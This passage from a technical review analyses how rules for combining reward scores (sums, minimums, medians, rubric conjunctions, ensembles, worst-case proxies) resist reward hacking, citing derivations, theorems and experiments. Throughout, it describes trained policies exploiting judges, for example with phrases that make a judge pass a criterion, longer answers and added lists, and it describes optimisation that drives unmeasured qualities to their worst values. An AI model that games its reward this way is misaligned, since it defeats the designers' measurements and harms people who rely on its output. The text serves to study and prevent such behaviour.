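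The measurements are uncertain too. Verma reports two evaluations of the same final model, with average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and doesn't resolve the conflict. Each evaluation used 500 questions per dataset. The 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy that first suggested reward hacking. The fall may still be real if the same procedure produced both of its figures, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Li and colleagues compared a sum, a minimum and a gate, using the same starting models and training budget.

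## Taking the lowest of several scores for the same goal

The rules compared so far combine scores for different goals. The 2016 suggestion was to take the minimum of several measurements of one goal. The argument for a minimum is simpler in this case, since a bad response gets a high reward only if every checker overrates it. How much this protects depends on how large the checkers' errors can be and how often they coincide.

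### The largest error among many responses

Suppose the designer has k safety checkers, and checker j's score is again G + ξⱼ, the response's true safety plus the checker's error. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This is a convenient stand-in for training because n measures how hard the optimiser searches.

The following derivation makes three assumptions. The errors are independent of one another and of G, they have the same distribution for every response, and each exceeds t with probability t^(−a) for any t above 1. (Every error is then at least 1, but an offset that all responses share doesn't affect their ranking.) The lowest of a response's k errors exceeds t only if all of them do, so

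P(lowest error > t) = (t^(−a))^k = t^(−ka).

The average can exceed t because of a single error, if that error is larger than about kt. Any of the k errors could be the large one, so for large t

P(average error > t) ≈ k (kt)^(−a) = k^(1−a) t^(−a).

Averaging makes large errors rarer by a constant factor and leaves the exponent at a, whereas the minimum multiplies the exponent by k.

The largest error among n responses is roughly the level that one response in n exceeds. Setting each probability to 1/n gives n^(1/a) for a single checker and n^(1/(ka)) for the minimum of k scores. With a = 2, four checkers and 10,000 responses, the largest error is about 100 for a single checker, 50 for the average and 3 for the minimum.

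This greatly changes which response the program keeps. If G follows a standard normal distribution, the safest of the 10,000 responses has a G of about 3.9. Under the same assumptions, choosing by one checker gives an average G of 0.03 and choosing by the average of four checkers gives 0.05, so both methods are close to choosing at random. Choosing by the minimum gives about 3.4.

A median gives some of the same protection. The median of five scores is badly inflated only if at least three of them are, so its tail exponent is 3a, compared with 5a for the minimum and a for the average. With a = 2 and 10,000 responses, the largest error is about 7 for the median, 2.5 for the minimum and 45 for the average. The median also tolerates one or two scores that are far too low. If errors are as heavy-tailed downwards as upwards, the minimum gives a good response a far too low score about k times as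 often as a single checker does. This matters mainly when the policy writes only one good response rather than many.

### When large errors are rare

The minimum loses its advantage if the errors follow a normal distribution. The probability that a standard normal error exceeds t falls off roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the probability that all k errors exceed t falls off as exp(−kt²/2). The average of k such errors has variance 1/k, so its tail also falls off as exp(−kt²/2). The two tails differ only by factors that change much more slowly with t.

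If G and the checkers' errors are all standard normal, the response that one checker scores highest out of 10,000 has an average G of about 2.7. Choosing by the average of four checkers raises this to about 3.4, and choosing by their minimum raises it to about 3.3. No rule can beat the average here, because when the errors are normal with equal variance, the average contains all the information the scores give about G. The minimum therefore protects against rare, very large errors but is slightly less accurate when there are none.

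### Errors that the checkers share

If the checkers also share an error c, for example because they all learned that polite responses are safe, taking the minimum doesn't remove it. If c has the same heavy tail as the checkers' separate errors, the largest shared error among 10,000 responses is again about 100.

A shared error can dominate even when it is much smaller than the separate errors. If c is typically a tenth their size, its largest value among 10,000 responses is about 10, roughly three times the 3.2 that remains of the separate errors after taking the minimum of four checkers. Adding a fifth checker reduces the 3.2 to 2.5 but leaves the shared error unchanged.

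The same point holds without any assumption about tails. If every checker scores an exploit at least δ higher than an honest response, the exploit's minimum score is also at least δ higher, because raising every score by at least δ raises the lowest by at least δ.

### The penalty for disagreement

The lowest of several scores underestimates G on average, even when each checker is unbiased. With standard normal errors, the expected minimum is 0.56 below G for two checkers and 1.03 below for four. This gap grows in proportion to the errors' standard deviation, so it can change the ranking when the checkers' errors vary more on some responses than on others. Suppose response A has a true safety of 0.5 and the checkers' errors on it have a standard deviation of 0.2, while response B has a true safety of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. With four checkers, the expected minimum is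 0.29 for A and −0.03 for B.

This penalty is useful if the checkers disagree about B because B is an exploit that fools some of them. But if they disagree because B is unusual, taking the minimum discourages the policy from writing anything unlike the responses the checkers were built on.

The bias also matters when the score has to reach a fixed pass mark. Suppose a response has a true safety of 0.6, the pass mark is 0.5, and each checker's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. One checker passes the response 84 percent of the time, and the average of four passes it 98 percent of the time. The minimum of four passes it only half the time, so a designer who replaces one checker with the minimum of several needs to lower the pass mark.

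Taking a minimum also discards the information that the checkers disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that books a flight for a user who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheaper ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and last 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. One reward function weights hours nine times as heavily as dollars, and the other does the reverse. The $9 flight scores highest under the first and the $1 flight under the second, but the $2 flight scores highest under their minimum.

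That may be a reasonable compromise, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should remain uncertain between the possible trade-offs and ask Alice before booking. They also point out that the two sources may be wrong about different features, so neither reward function may be entirely right. They therefore want the assistant to consider every reward function that combines the two feature by feature.

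### Why a conjunction of different criteria is not protected

A conjunction over a rubric also takes the lowest of many verdicts, but each verdict is about a different criterion. If ten criteria have one judge each, no criterion has a second score to check the first against.

Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of the criteria a response meets and wrongly passes 5 percent of those it misses, with independent errors. A response that meets all ten criteria then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the conjunction rejects about 40 percent of these responses. A response that misses exactly one criterion passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3 percent. If 5 percent of a policy's responses meet all ten criteria and 50 percent miss exactly one, then, ignoring responses that miss more than one, about a third of those that earn the reward miss a criterion.

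In practice, a single judge model often gives all ten verdicts, and its mistakes probably cluster on the same responses. The share of good responses rejected would then be between 5 and 40 percent.

Random mistakes of this kind slow training down without misdirecting it, because a fully good response still earns the reward about 19 times as often as one that misses a single criterion. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the policy finds a phrase that always makes the judge pass one criterion, a response that uses the phrase and meets only the other nine criteria earns the reward with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63. A response that meets all ten without the phrase earns it slightly less often.

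The remedy is to measure each criterion more than once. The table assumes that three independent judges score each criterion, with the same error rates as before, and that all ten criteria must be met.

| How a response passes one criterion | Fully good responses rejected | Responses with one miss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge passes it | 40% | 3.2% |
| All three judges pass it | 79% | 0.003% |
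| At least two of three judges pass it | 7% | 0.7% |

Requiring unanimity within each criterion almost eliminates false passes but also rejects most of the good responses. A majority vote, which is the median of three 0/1 verdicts, reduces both kinds of error. A designer who wants every criterion to count can therefore require a response to pass all of them, while using a more forgiving rule than unanimity to judge each one. Neither unanimity nor a majority vote protects against a phrase that fools all three judges.

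### Experiments with ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the minimum in a setting where the true objective is known, because a reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained five much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiment, on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. The five differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

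They compared a single reward model with the average of the five, the minimum of the five, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They looked for overoptimisation, in which the small models' score keeps rising while the large model's score falls. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

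In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, taking the minimum without a KL penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Combining the minimum with a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The derivation above predicts that gains shrink in this way even when errors are independent. With a = 2 and 10,000 responses, the largest error falls from 100 with one checker to 10 with two, 4.6 with three, 3.2 with four and 2.5 with five.

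These results favour the minimum partly because of the experimental design. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the noise didn't give the small models any particular bias. The large model also defines the true objective, so any preference it shares with the small models, such as one for long answers, can't show up as an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some of their ensembles contain five models from different pretraining runs, and others contain five fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model.

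A reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so two models can fit the data equally well with different zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore first added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about which response was best. Given the same 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time. Combining scores can reduce errors that differ between models in this way.

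The next table gives results for the ensembles with different pretraining. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the unoptimised policy, according to a larger reward model. The program chose from 64 responses for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Average | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
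| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

The minimum beat a single model every time but beat the average only once, with the smallest and noisiest summary models. Normally distributed errors would produce the small differences seen in favour of the average. The test also put much less pressure on the scores than choosing among 12,500 responses would. With heavy-tailed errors and a = 2, a single model's largest error is about 8 among 64 responses and 112 among 12,500, so this experiment doesn't show how the minimum would compare in a search over many more responses.

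Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than choosing among 64 responses does. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't report results for the minimum under reinforcement learning, but they tested the average minus the standard deviation, which also penalises disagreement. With the smallest dialogue models and the weakest KL penalty used for them, a policy trained on a single reward model scored −0.35 on the larger reward model. Training on the average of five reward models gave 1.22, and training with the disagreement penalty gave 0.64. With the smallest summary models, the corresponding scores were −1.78, −0.82 and −0.96. Penalising disagreement did not improve on a plain average in either case, although overoptimisation was most severe in these settings.

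Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that the whole ensemble rewards. In the human preference data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses contain lists. After training on an ensemble, roughly 50 percent of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble changed in similar ways.

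These tests averaged the ensemble's scores, so they don't directly measure what a minimum would do. For length and missing numbers, all the members pushed in the same direction, so a minimum would have no opposing score to select. A minimum might have reduced the use of lists, because only three of the five members led to policies that used them about half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues' suggested explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it. Training moves the policy towards those distant cases. More diverse models would help, and the ensembles whose members had different pretraining did do better than those whose members shared it. But pretraining several large models is expensive, and later work has mostly looked for cheaper ensembles. According to *UMM-RM* (2025),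 a paper on combining specialised reward models, one approach gives a single network several output layers, and another trains a small set of extra weights for each member. The second works better against reward hacking, which would make sense if members that share more of the network also share more errors.

### The worst case over every plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from one proxy reward instead of training several reward models. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Any of these functions could be the true reward, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the one that scores it lowest.

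The set is infinite, but the minimum has an exact formula. Let P be the proxy, rescaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour, and rescale the other rewards in the same way. Every reward in the set then has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The first part is fixed. The least favourable Z is the one that is lowest wherever the new policy π acts in some way more often than the reference policy did. For that Z, the new policy's average reward is

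r E[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²),

where E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Suppose r = 0.4 and training raises the average proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the policy achieves this with the smallest possible change in behaviour, χ² is 1 and the worst case is a gain of 0.4. If it achieves it through more drastic changes, with a χ² of 5, the worst case is a loss of 1.4.

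Taking the minimum over such a large set therefore penalises unfamiliar behaviour. This addresses the weakness Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles, because the penalty grows with distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward models disagree. In situations the reference policy never encountered, nothing restricts the possible rewards, so the worst case is unlimited.

Liu and colleagues prove that the new policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least the value of the formula, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The proof assumes that the true reward is in the set and that the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do. They tested the method on four simulated control problems and on training a language model, and compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy. The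 reference policy scores 0 on every measure.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

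The max-min policy had a better worst case on every task. It also avoided the table's one clear case of reward hacking, which occurred in the pandemic simulation. The proxy there left out political costs, and ORPO's policy did worse than the reference policy. On three of the five tasks, though, the max-min policy earned less true reward than ORPO's, because it was trained to do well under reward functions that turned out not to be the true one.

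The worst cases are all negative, so for each trained policy the set contains some reward function under which the policy does worse than the reference. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking in any of these experiments, even though true reward rose in all five.

The results also depend heavily on r, which a designer has to guess. In the tomato simulation, the reference policy's true reward on the original scale was 5.96. Max-min training raised it to between 6.65 and 8.24 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6, but gave 1.02 or less at every other value tested. In traffic control, r was tested from 0.1 to 0.8, and only 0.3 and 0.4 improved on the reference policy. A very low r should in theory keep the policy close to the reference, so the poor results at very low values probably come from the training procedure, which has to estimate how often each policy takes each action. Liu and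 colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value.

In the language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on an ensemble like those Eisenstein and colleagues studied. True reward on the original scale rose from 15.97 to 16.12 with the ensemble, 16.32 with max-min and 16.51 with ORPO. The ensemble's policy had the highest proxy reward of the three, so a larger share of its apparent gain was spurious. Liu and colleagues see the methods as complementary, since an ensemble could supply a better starting proxy for max-min training.

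Allowing every correlated function makes the minimum very pessimistic, because many of those functions are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a smaller set, containing only weighted sums of known features such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This raised true reward from 12.7 to 16.5 in traffic control and from 1.3 to 3.7 in the pandemic simulation. The worst case within the smaller set was positive for both tasks, at 0.20 and 0.65, so the new policy scored higher than the reference under every reward function in the set. When they recalculated the worst case using the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy had left out, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

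## Goals that no score measures

In the traffic and pandemic simulations, worst-case training lost its guarantee of improvement once the true reward could depend on features that the proxy left out. A minimum over different goals has the same weakness, because although it stops a policy from sacrificing one measured goal for another, the policy can still improve on all of them by sacrificing something that no checker measures.

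### A proxy that mentions only some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm this gap can do. A designer's utility U(s) depends on L attributes of the world, s₁, …, s_L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute therefore means lowering another. Each attribute sᵢ has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

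The designer gives an agent a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The agent then changes the world gradually until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that, for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy of this kind, if the state converges to a point, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible value there.

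That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value b_k of an unmentioned attribute k may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Optimisation is u-costly if driving the proxy to its highest attainable value always brings U down to u or below. If the proxy only keeps returning towards that value, U may reach u only from time to time. The theorem shows that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. The second is that for every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

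Compactness means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three conditions together are sufficient for it:

- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Each ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some fixed positive number.
- The ratio of ∂U/∂sᵢ to ∂C/∂sᵢ, which they call the attribute's sensitivity, never rises as sᵢ increases and tends to zero.

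Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. Utility can rise to 20 on the way, at (5, 5, 5, 5), but optimisation ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. A designer who checked the results early would have seen only improvement. Taking the minimum of the two measured attributes leads to the same final state, because under the limit on squares an even split already maximises their sum.

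### Nine hours for three rooms

The sum and the minimum behave differently when the effort per unit of improvement is constant. Suppose a robot has nine hours to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each hour adds one unit of cleanliness to a room. Only the attic and the bedroom have sensors. The owner's utility is −(e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−k)), where a, b and k are the cleanliness of the three rooms, so an extra hour is worth most in the dirtiest room. This utility and budget meet all three sufficient conditions.

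| Reward | Attic, bedroom, kitchen | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of attic and bedroom, least even split | 9, 0, 0 | −2.00 |
| Sum of attic and bedroom, even split | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | −1.02 |
| Minimum of attic and bedroom | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | −1.02 |
| Owner's own choice | 3, 3, 3 | −0.15 |

The sum is the same however the nine hours are divided between the two measured rooms. Maximising the minimum selects the division that is best for the owner, but it leaves the kitchen at zero, just as maximising the sum does. If the robot had stopped after spending two hours on each room, the owner's utility would have been −0.41, better than the result of maximising the minimum.

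Suppose the robot can also clean a measured room by carrying its clutter to the kitchen, which lets the kitchen fall as low as −5. Maximizing the minimum then leads to (7, 7, −5), with a utility of −148.4, while the least even split that maximizes the sum is (14, 0, −5), with a utility of −149.4. Balancing the measured rooms still adds about 1 to utility, but the kitchen subtracts about 148. If the kitchen can fall to −10, it subtracts about 22,000.

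The two theorems cover a weighted sum, a soft minimum and, for positive scores, a product, but not the minimum, because raising only the higher of two scores leaves the minimum unchanged. A small change to the proof extends it to the minimum. In any state where the kitchen is above its lowest value, the robot can let it get slightly worse and use the time saved to raise both measured rooms by the same small amount. The minimum rises, so the original state wasn't optimal. The unlimited loss extends to the minimum in the same way, because from the best state with utility of at least u, the robot can always raise the minimum further if the kitchen can fall far enough.

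A 0/1 conjunction differs because it gives no extra reward for improvement beyond its thresholds. If the attic and bedroom each need a cleanliness of 3, then (3, 3, 3) earns full reward, and so does (4.5, 4.5, 0), where the last number is the kitchen's. The reward gives the robot no reason either to neglect the kitchen or to clean it. This holds only if the robot can meet the thresholds with certainty. A language model usually can't, so its expected reward still rises with anything that makes passing more likely, such as the longer answers in the medical experiment.

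### Agents that partly share the objective

In practice, training rarely drives every unmeasured quality to its lowest value. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this by assuming that the agent already cares somewhat about what the designer wants. The paper adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

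In this model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort as if it gave each measured quality a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the designer's weight, rᵢ is the weight in the reward, and λ is how far the reward, rather than the designer's objective, drives behaviour. If all the wᵢ and rᵢ are 1 and a room's cleanliness is the square root of the hours spent on it, the robot divides its hours in proportion to the squares of the combined weights. With λ = 0.5, it spends 4 hours on each of the two measured rooms and 1 hour on the unmeasured kitchen. With λ = 0.9, the kitchen gets less than three minutes.

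Wang and Huang prove that each unmeasured quality gets at most as much effort as the designer would choose, and that the overall result is worse for the designer. Their agent maximises a weighted sum, so the proof doesn't directly cover an agent that maximises a minimum.

### Pairs of rewards that never reverse

An incomplete proxy is one way to get a hackable pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues ask more generally when a pair is unhackable. Their main theorem is that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are equivalent, meaning they rank all its policies identically. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same value under it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by sufficiently small changes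 in action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, so the theorem applies to it in every such environment.

The proof depends on the value of a policy being linear. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, then

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a).

For a given reward function, policies with equal value lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two reward functions cross, one value is higher and the other lower in a wedge between them than at the crossing point. Any open set of policies includes some in that wedge, so the two reward functions rank some policies in opposite orders. They avoid this reversal only if their surfaces coincide and both values increase in the same direction.

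Taking a minimum at each step doesn't get round this, because

R_min(s, a) = min( R₁(s, a), …, Rₙ(s, a) )

assigns one number to each state and action, which makes it an ordinary reward function. How the designer arrived at that number is irrelevant to the theorem, so it covers products, soft minimums and gates too. For an assistant that gives a single response, two non-trivial rewards are equivalent only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A minimum of correctness and brevity is therefore unhackable only for a designer whose true reward is that minimum, up to scale and starting point.

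Even a minimum that includes every goal can fail this test. In Skalse and colleagues' house-cleaning example, the owner values each clean room at one point. Suppose the reward is 1 if all three rooms are clean and 0 otherwise. A policy that cleans every room half the time and none the other half has an expected reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. A policy that always cleans only the attic and kitchen has an expected reward of 0 and a true value of 2. A sum with equal weights would match the owner's values exactly.

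### Fewer policies, or a minimum over returns

In that example, the reversal depends on the robot acting at random. If it must pick one of its eight possible cleaning plans and stick to it, no two plans reverse order. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Neither version guarantees that a designer's proxy is one of these unhackable functions.

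The theorem still applies to the set of policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain an open set.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can reach don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite policy set of this kind that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions and another that doesn't, and they leave the general question open.

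A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the optimal policy for a corrected proxy is at least as good as a reference policy under the true reward. This rules out a reversal between those two policies, but reversals between other pairs remain possible.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly if the designer ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns, min(J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π)). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no ordinary reward function can reproduce this ranking unless one score has the lowest expected return for every policy. However, near a policy where brevity is strictly lowest, the minimum equals the expected brevity score, so reversals still exist there unless the true reward ranks policies exactly as brevity does. If correctness is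 lowest for other policies, the true reward would also have to rank policies as correctness does to avoid reversals near them.

### Adding a score for every failure

The obvious remedy is for the owner to put a sensor in the kitchen. In the nine-hour example, this works perfectly with a minimum, which now leads to (3, 3, 3), whereas a sum of the three scores is still the same for (3, 3, 3) and (9, 0, 0). A new score therefore helps more in a minimum than in a sum. The medical experiment also gives some support for adding scores, since an added appropriateness criterion helped with both kinds of reward.

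As the list of criteria grows, a conjunction becomes more likely to reject a response that meets all of them, because the judge has more chances to make an error. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judge models with a panel of three stronger ones. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected a criterion in 3.2 percent of all its verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 6.8 percent. If responses met half of the criteria, the two models wrongly rejected 6.4 and 13.6 percent of the criteria that were met. The table shows how often a response that meets every criterion would pass a conjunction at these error rates, assuming independent errors.

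| Number of criteria | Passes with GPT-OSS-120B | Passes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 48% |
| 10 | 52% | 23% |
| 20 | 27% | 5% |
| 30 | 14% | 1% |

With the better judge, every ten or so extra criteria halve the chance that a fully good response gets any reward. If the criterion scores were averaged instead, the same errors would reduce that response's reward by about 6 percent, however long the list. Asking three judges about each criterion and taking a majority vote would lessen the loss, but a list of 30 criteria would then need 90 verdicts per response.

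The number of possible failures may also grow faster than anyone can write scores for them. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality to check, and that each interacting pair of tools adds another. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools create about 32 qualities to check and a hundred tools create 2,575. Two scores per tool would cover about 62 percent of the qualities with ten tools and 8 percent with a hundred. This counts all qualities equally, though, and a single broad score, such as a user's overall rating, might cover many of them, though less reliably.

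Unforeseen failures are harder still. One response is to add rules during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the developers of DR Tulu, a research assistant, kept generating negative rules for the exploits they detected. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics updated this way adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each prompt's responses on a random subset of its criteria, redrawn at every training step. This makes the target less fixed but doesn't add any missing criteria.

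Correcting the reward after a failure is reasonable if the failure does little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. They are concerned about very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective in a complex environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to catastrophe even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. By the time the first such failure occurs, it could be too late for a new score to help.

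### Limiting what the agent changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that don't require a complete list of attributes. One is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the robot starts with two units in each room and three spare hours, and can't change the kitchen, it maximizes the minimum of the other two rooms by reaching (3.5, 3.5, 2). This raises the owner's utility from −0.41 to −0.20, close to the best possible −0.15. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large, unknown set of things.

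The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and gives the agent a proxy that matches the true utility as long as the other attributes stay fixed. Small improvements in the proxy are then guaranteed to improve the true utility, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. Without that condition, the agent might sacrifice a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off at once. The designer must also notice which attributes have become most urgent, including any that no sensor measures.

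A KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy. It protects qualities that nobody listed, but a penalty strong enough to do so also prevents most of the intended learning, as in the medical experiment.

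## Near-zero gradients and lost learning signal

A KL penalty protects unmeasured qualities by slowing learning, and a conjunction can slow learning even without a penalty. A minimum depends only on the lowest score, so improving the others doesn't raise the reward. A product multiplies the effect of changing one score by all the other scores, so that effect is tiny when several of them are low. A 0/1 conjunction over many criteria gives almost every response a reward of zero.

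### How much each score moves the reward

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the reward rises as score i rises, with the other scores fixed. Fuzzy logic gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so its versions of AND are also combining rules, and researchers in the field have compared the gradients of many of them. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) examines which are useful when a neural network outputs the degrees of truth and training follows the gradient of a logical formula.

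Three of the rules they studied have not come up yet. The Łukasiewicz conjunction is max(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0). The log-product is log x₁ + … + log xₙ. The root-mean-square rule is 1 − E, where E, the square root of the average of (1 − xᵢ)², measures how far the scores are from 1. The table gives the gradients when ten scores are all 0.5, and when one is 0.1 and the other nine are 0.9.

| Rule | Gradient on xᵢ | All at 0.5 | The score at 0.1 | Each score at 0.9 |
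|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1 for a single lowest score, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | product of the other scores | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean M | M/(nxᵢ) | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Power mean M, p = −1 | M²/(nxᵢ²) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.5 | exp(−xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−xⱼ/T) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.1 | exp(−xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−xⱼ/T) | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
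| Log-product | 1/xᵢ | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Root-mean-square | (1 − xᵢ)/(nE) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if the scores add up to more than n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate of Li and colleagues has a gradient of (1 + λx_A)/(1 + λ) with respect to the primary score and λx_P/(1 + λ) with respect to the auxiliary score. When the primary score is near zero, the auxiliary gradient is also near zero, but the primary gradient never falls below 1/(1 + λ).

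The product's gradient is smallest when the scores are all low, which is when the response most needs to improve. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this is not a sensible way to learn. The Łukasiewicz conjunction is worse because, with ten scores, it has a nonzero gradient only if their average is above 0.9, which is true of one in 3.6 million random sets of scores. Removing its floor at zero would restore the gradient everywhere, but it would then rank responses exactly as the average does.

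GRPO doesn't compute gradients of the scores, and its rescaling makes up for a product's small size. A product's tiny gradients therefore do the most harm when an optimiser follows them directly or when the designer adds the product to a larger reward. Rescaling can't help when the rewards are exactly equal, as they often are under a minimum or a 0/1 conjunction.

### One score at a time

Van Krieken and colleagues call a rule single-passing if at most one score has a non-zero gradient. The minimum is single-passing, so a trainer computes every score but learns from only one. This is especially wasteful when the lowest score is an exception to the rule. In their example, the rule is that all ravens are black, and someone has thrown red paint over one raven. The minimum applies the whole gradient to the network's correct description of that raven. Likewise, a checker that wrongly gives a response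 its lowest score would receive all the gradient.

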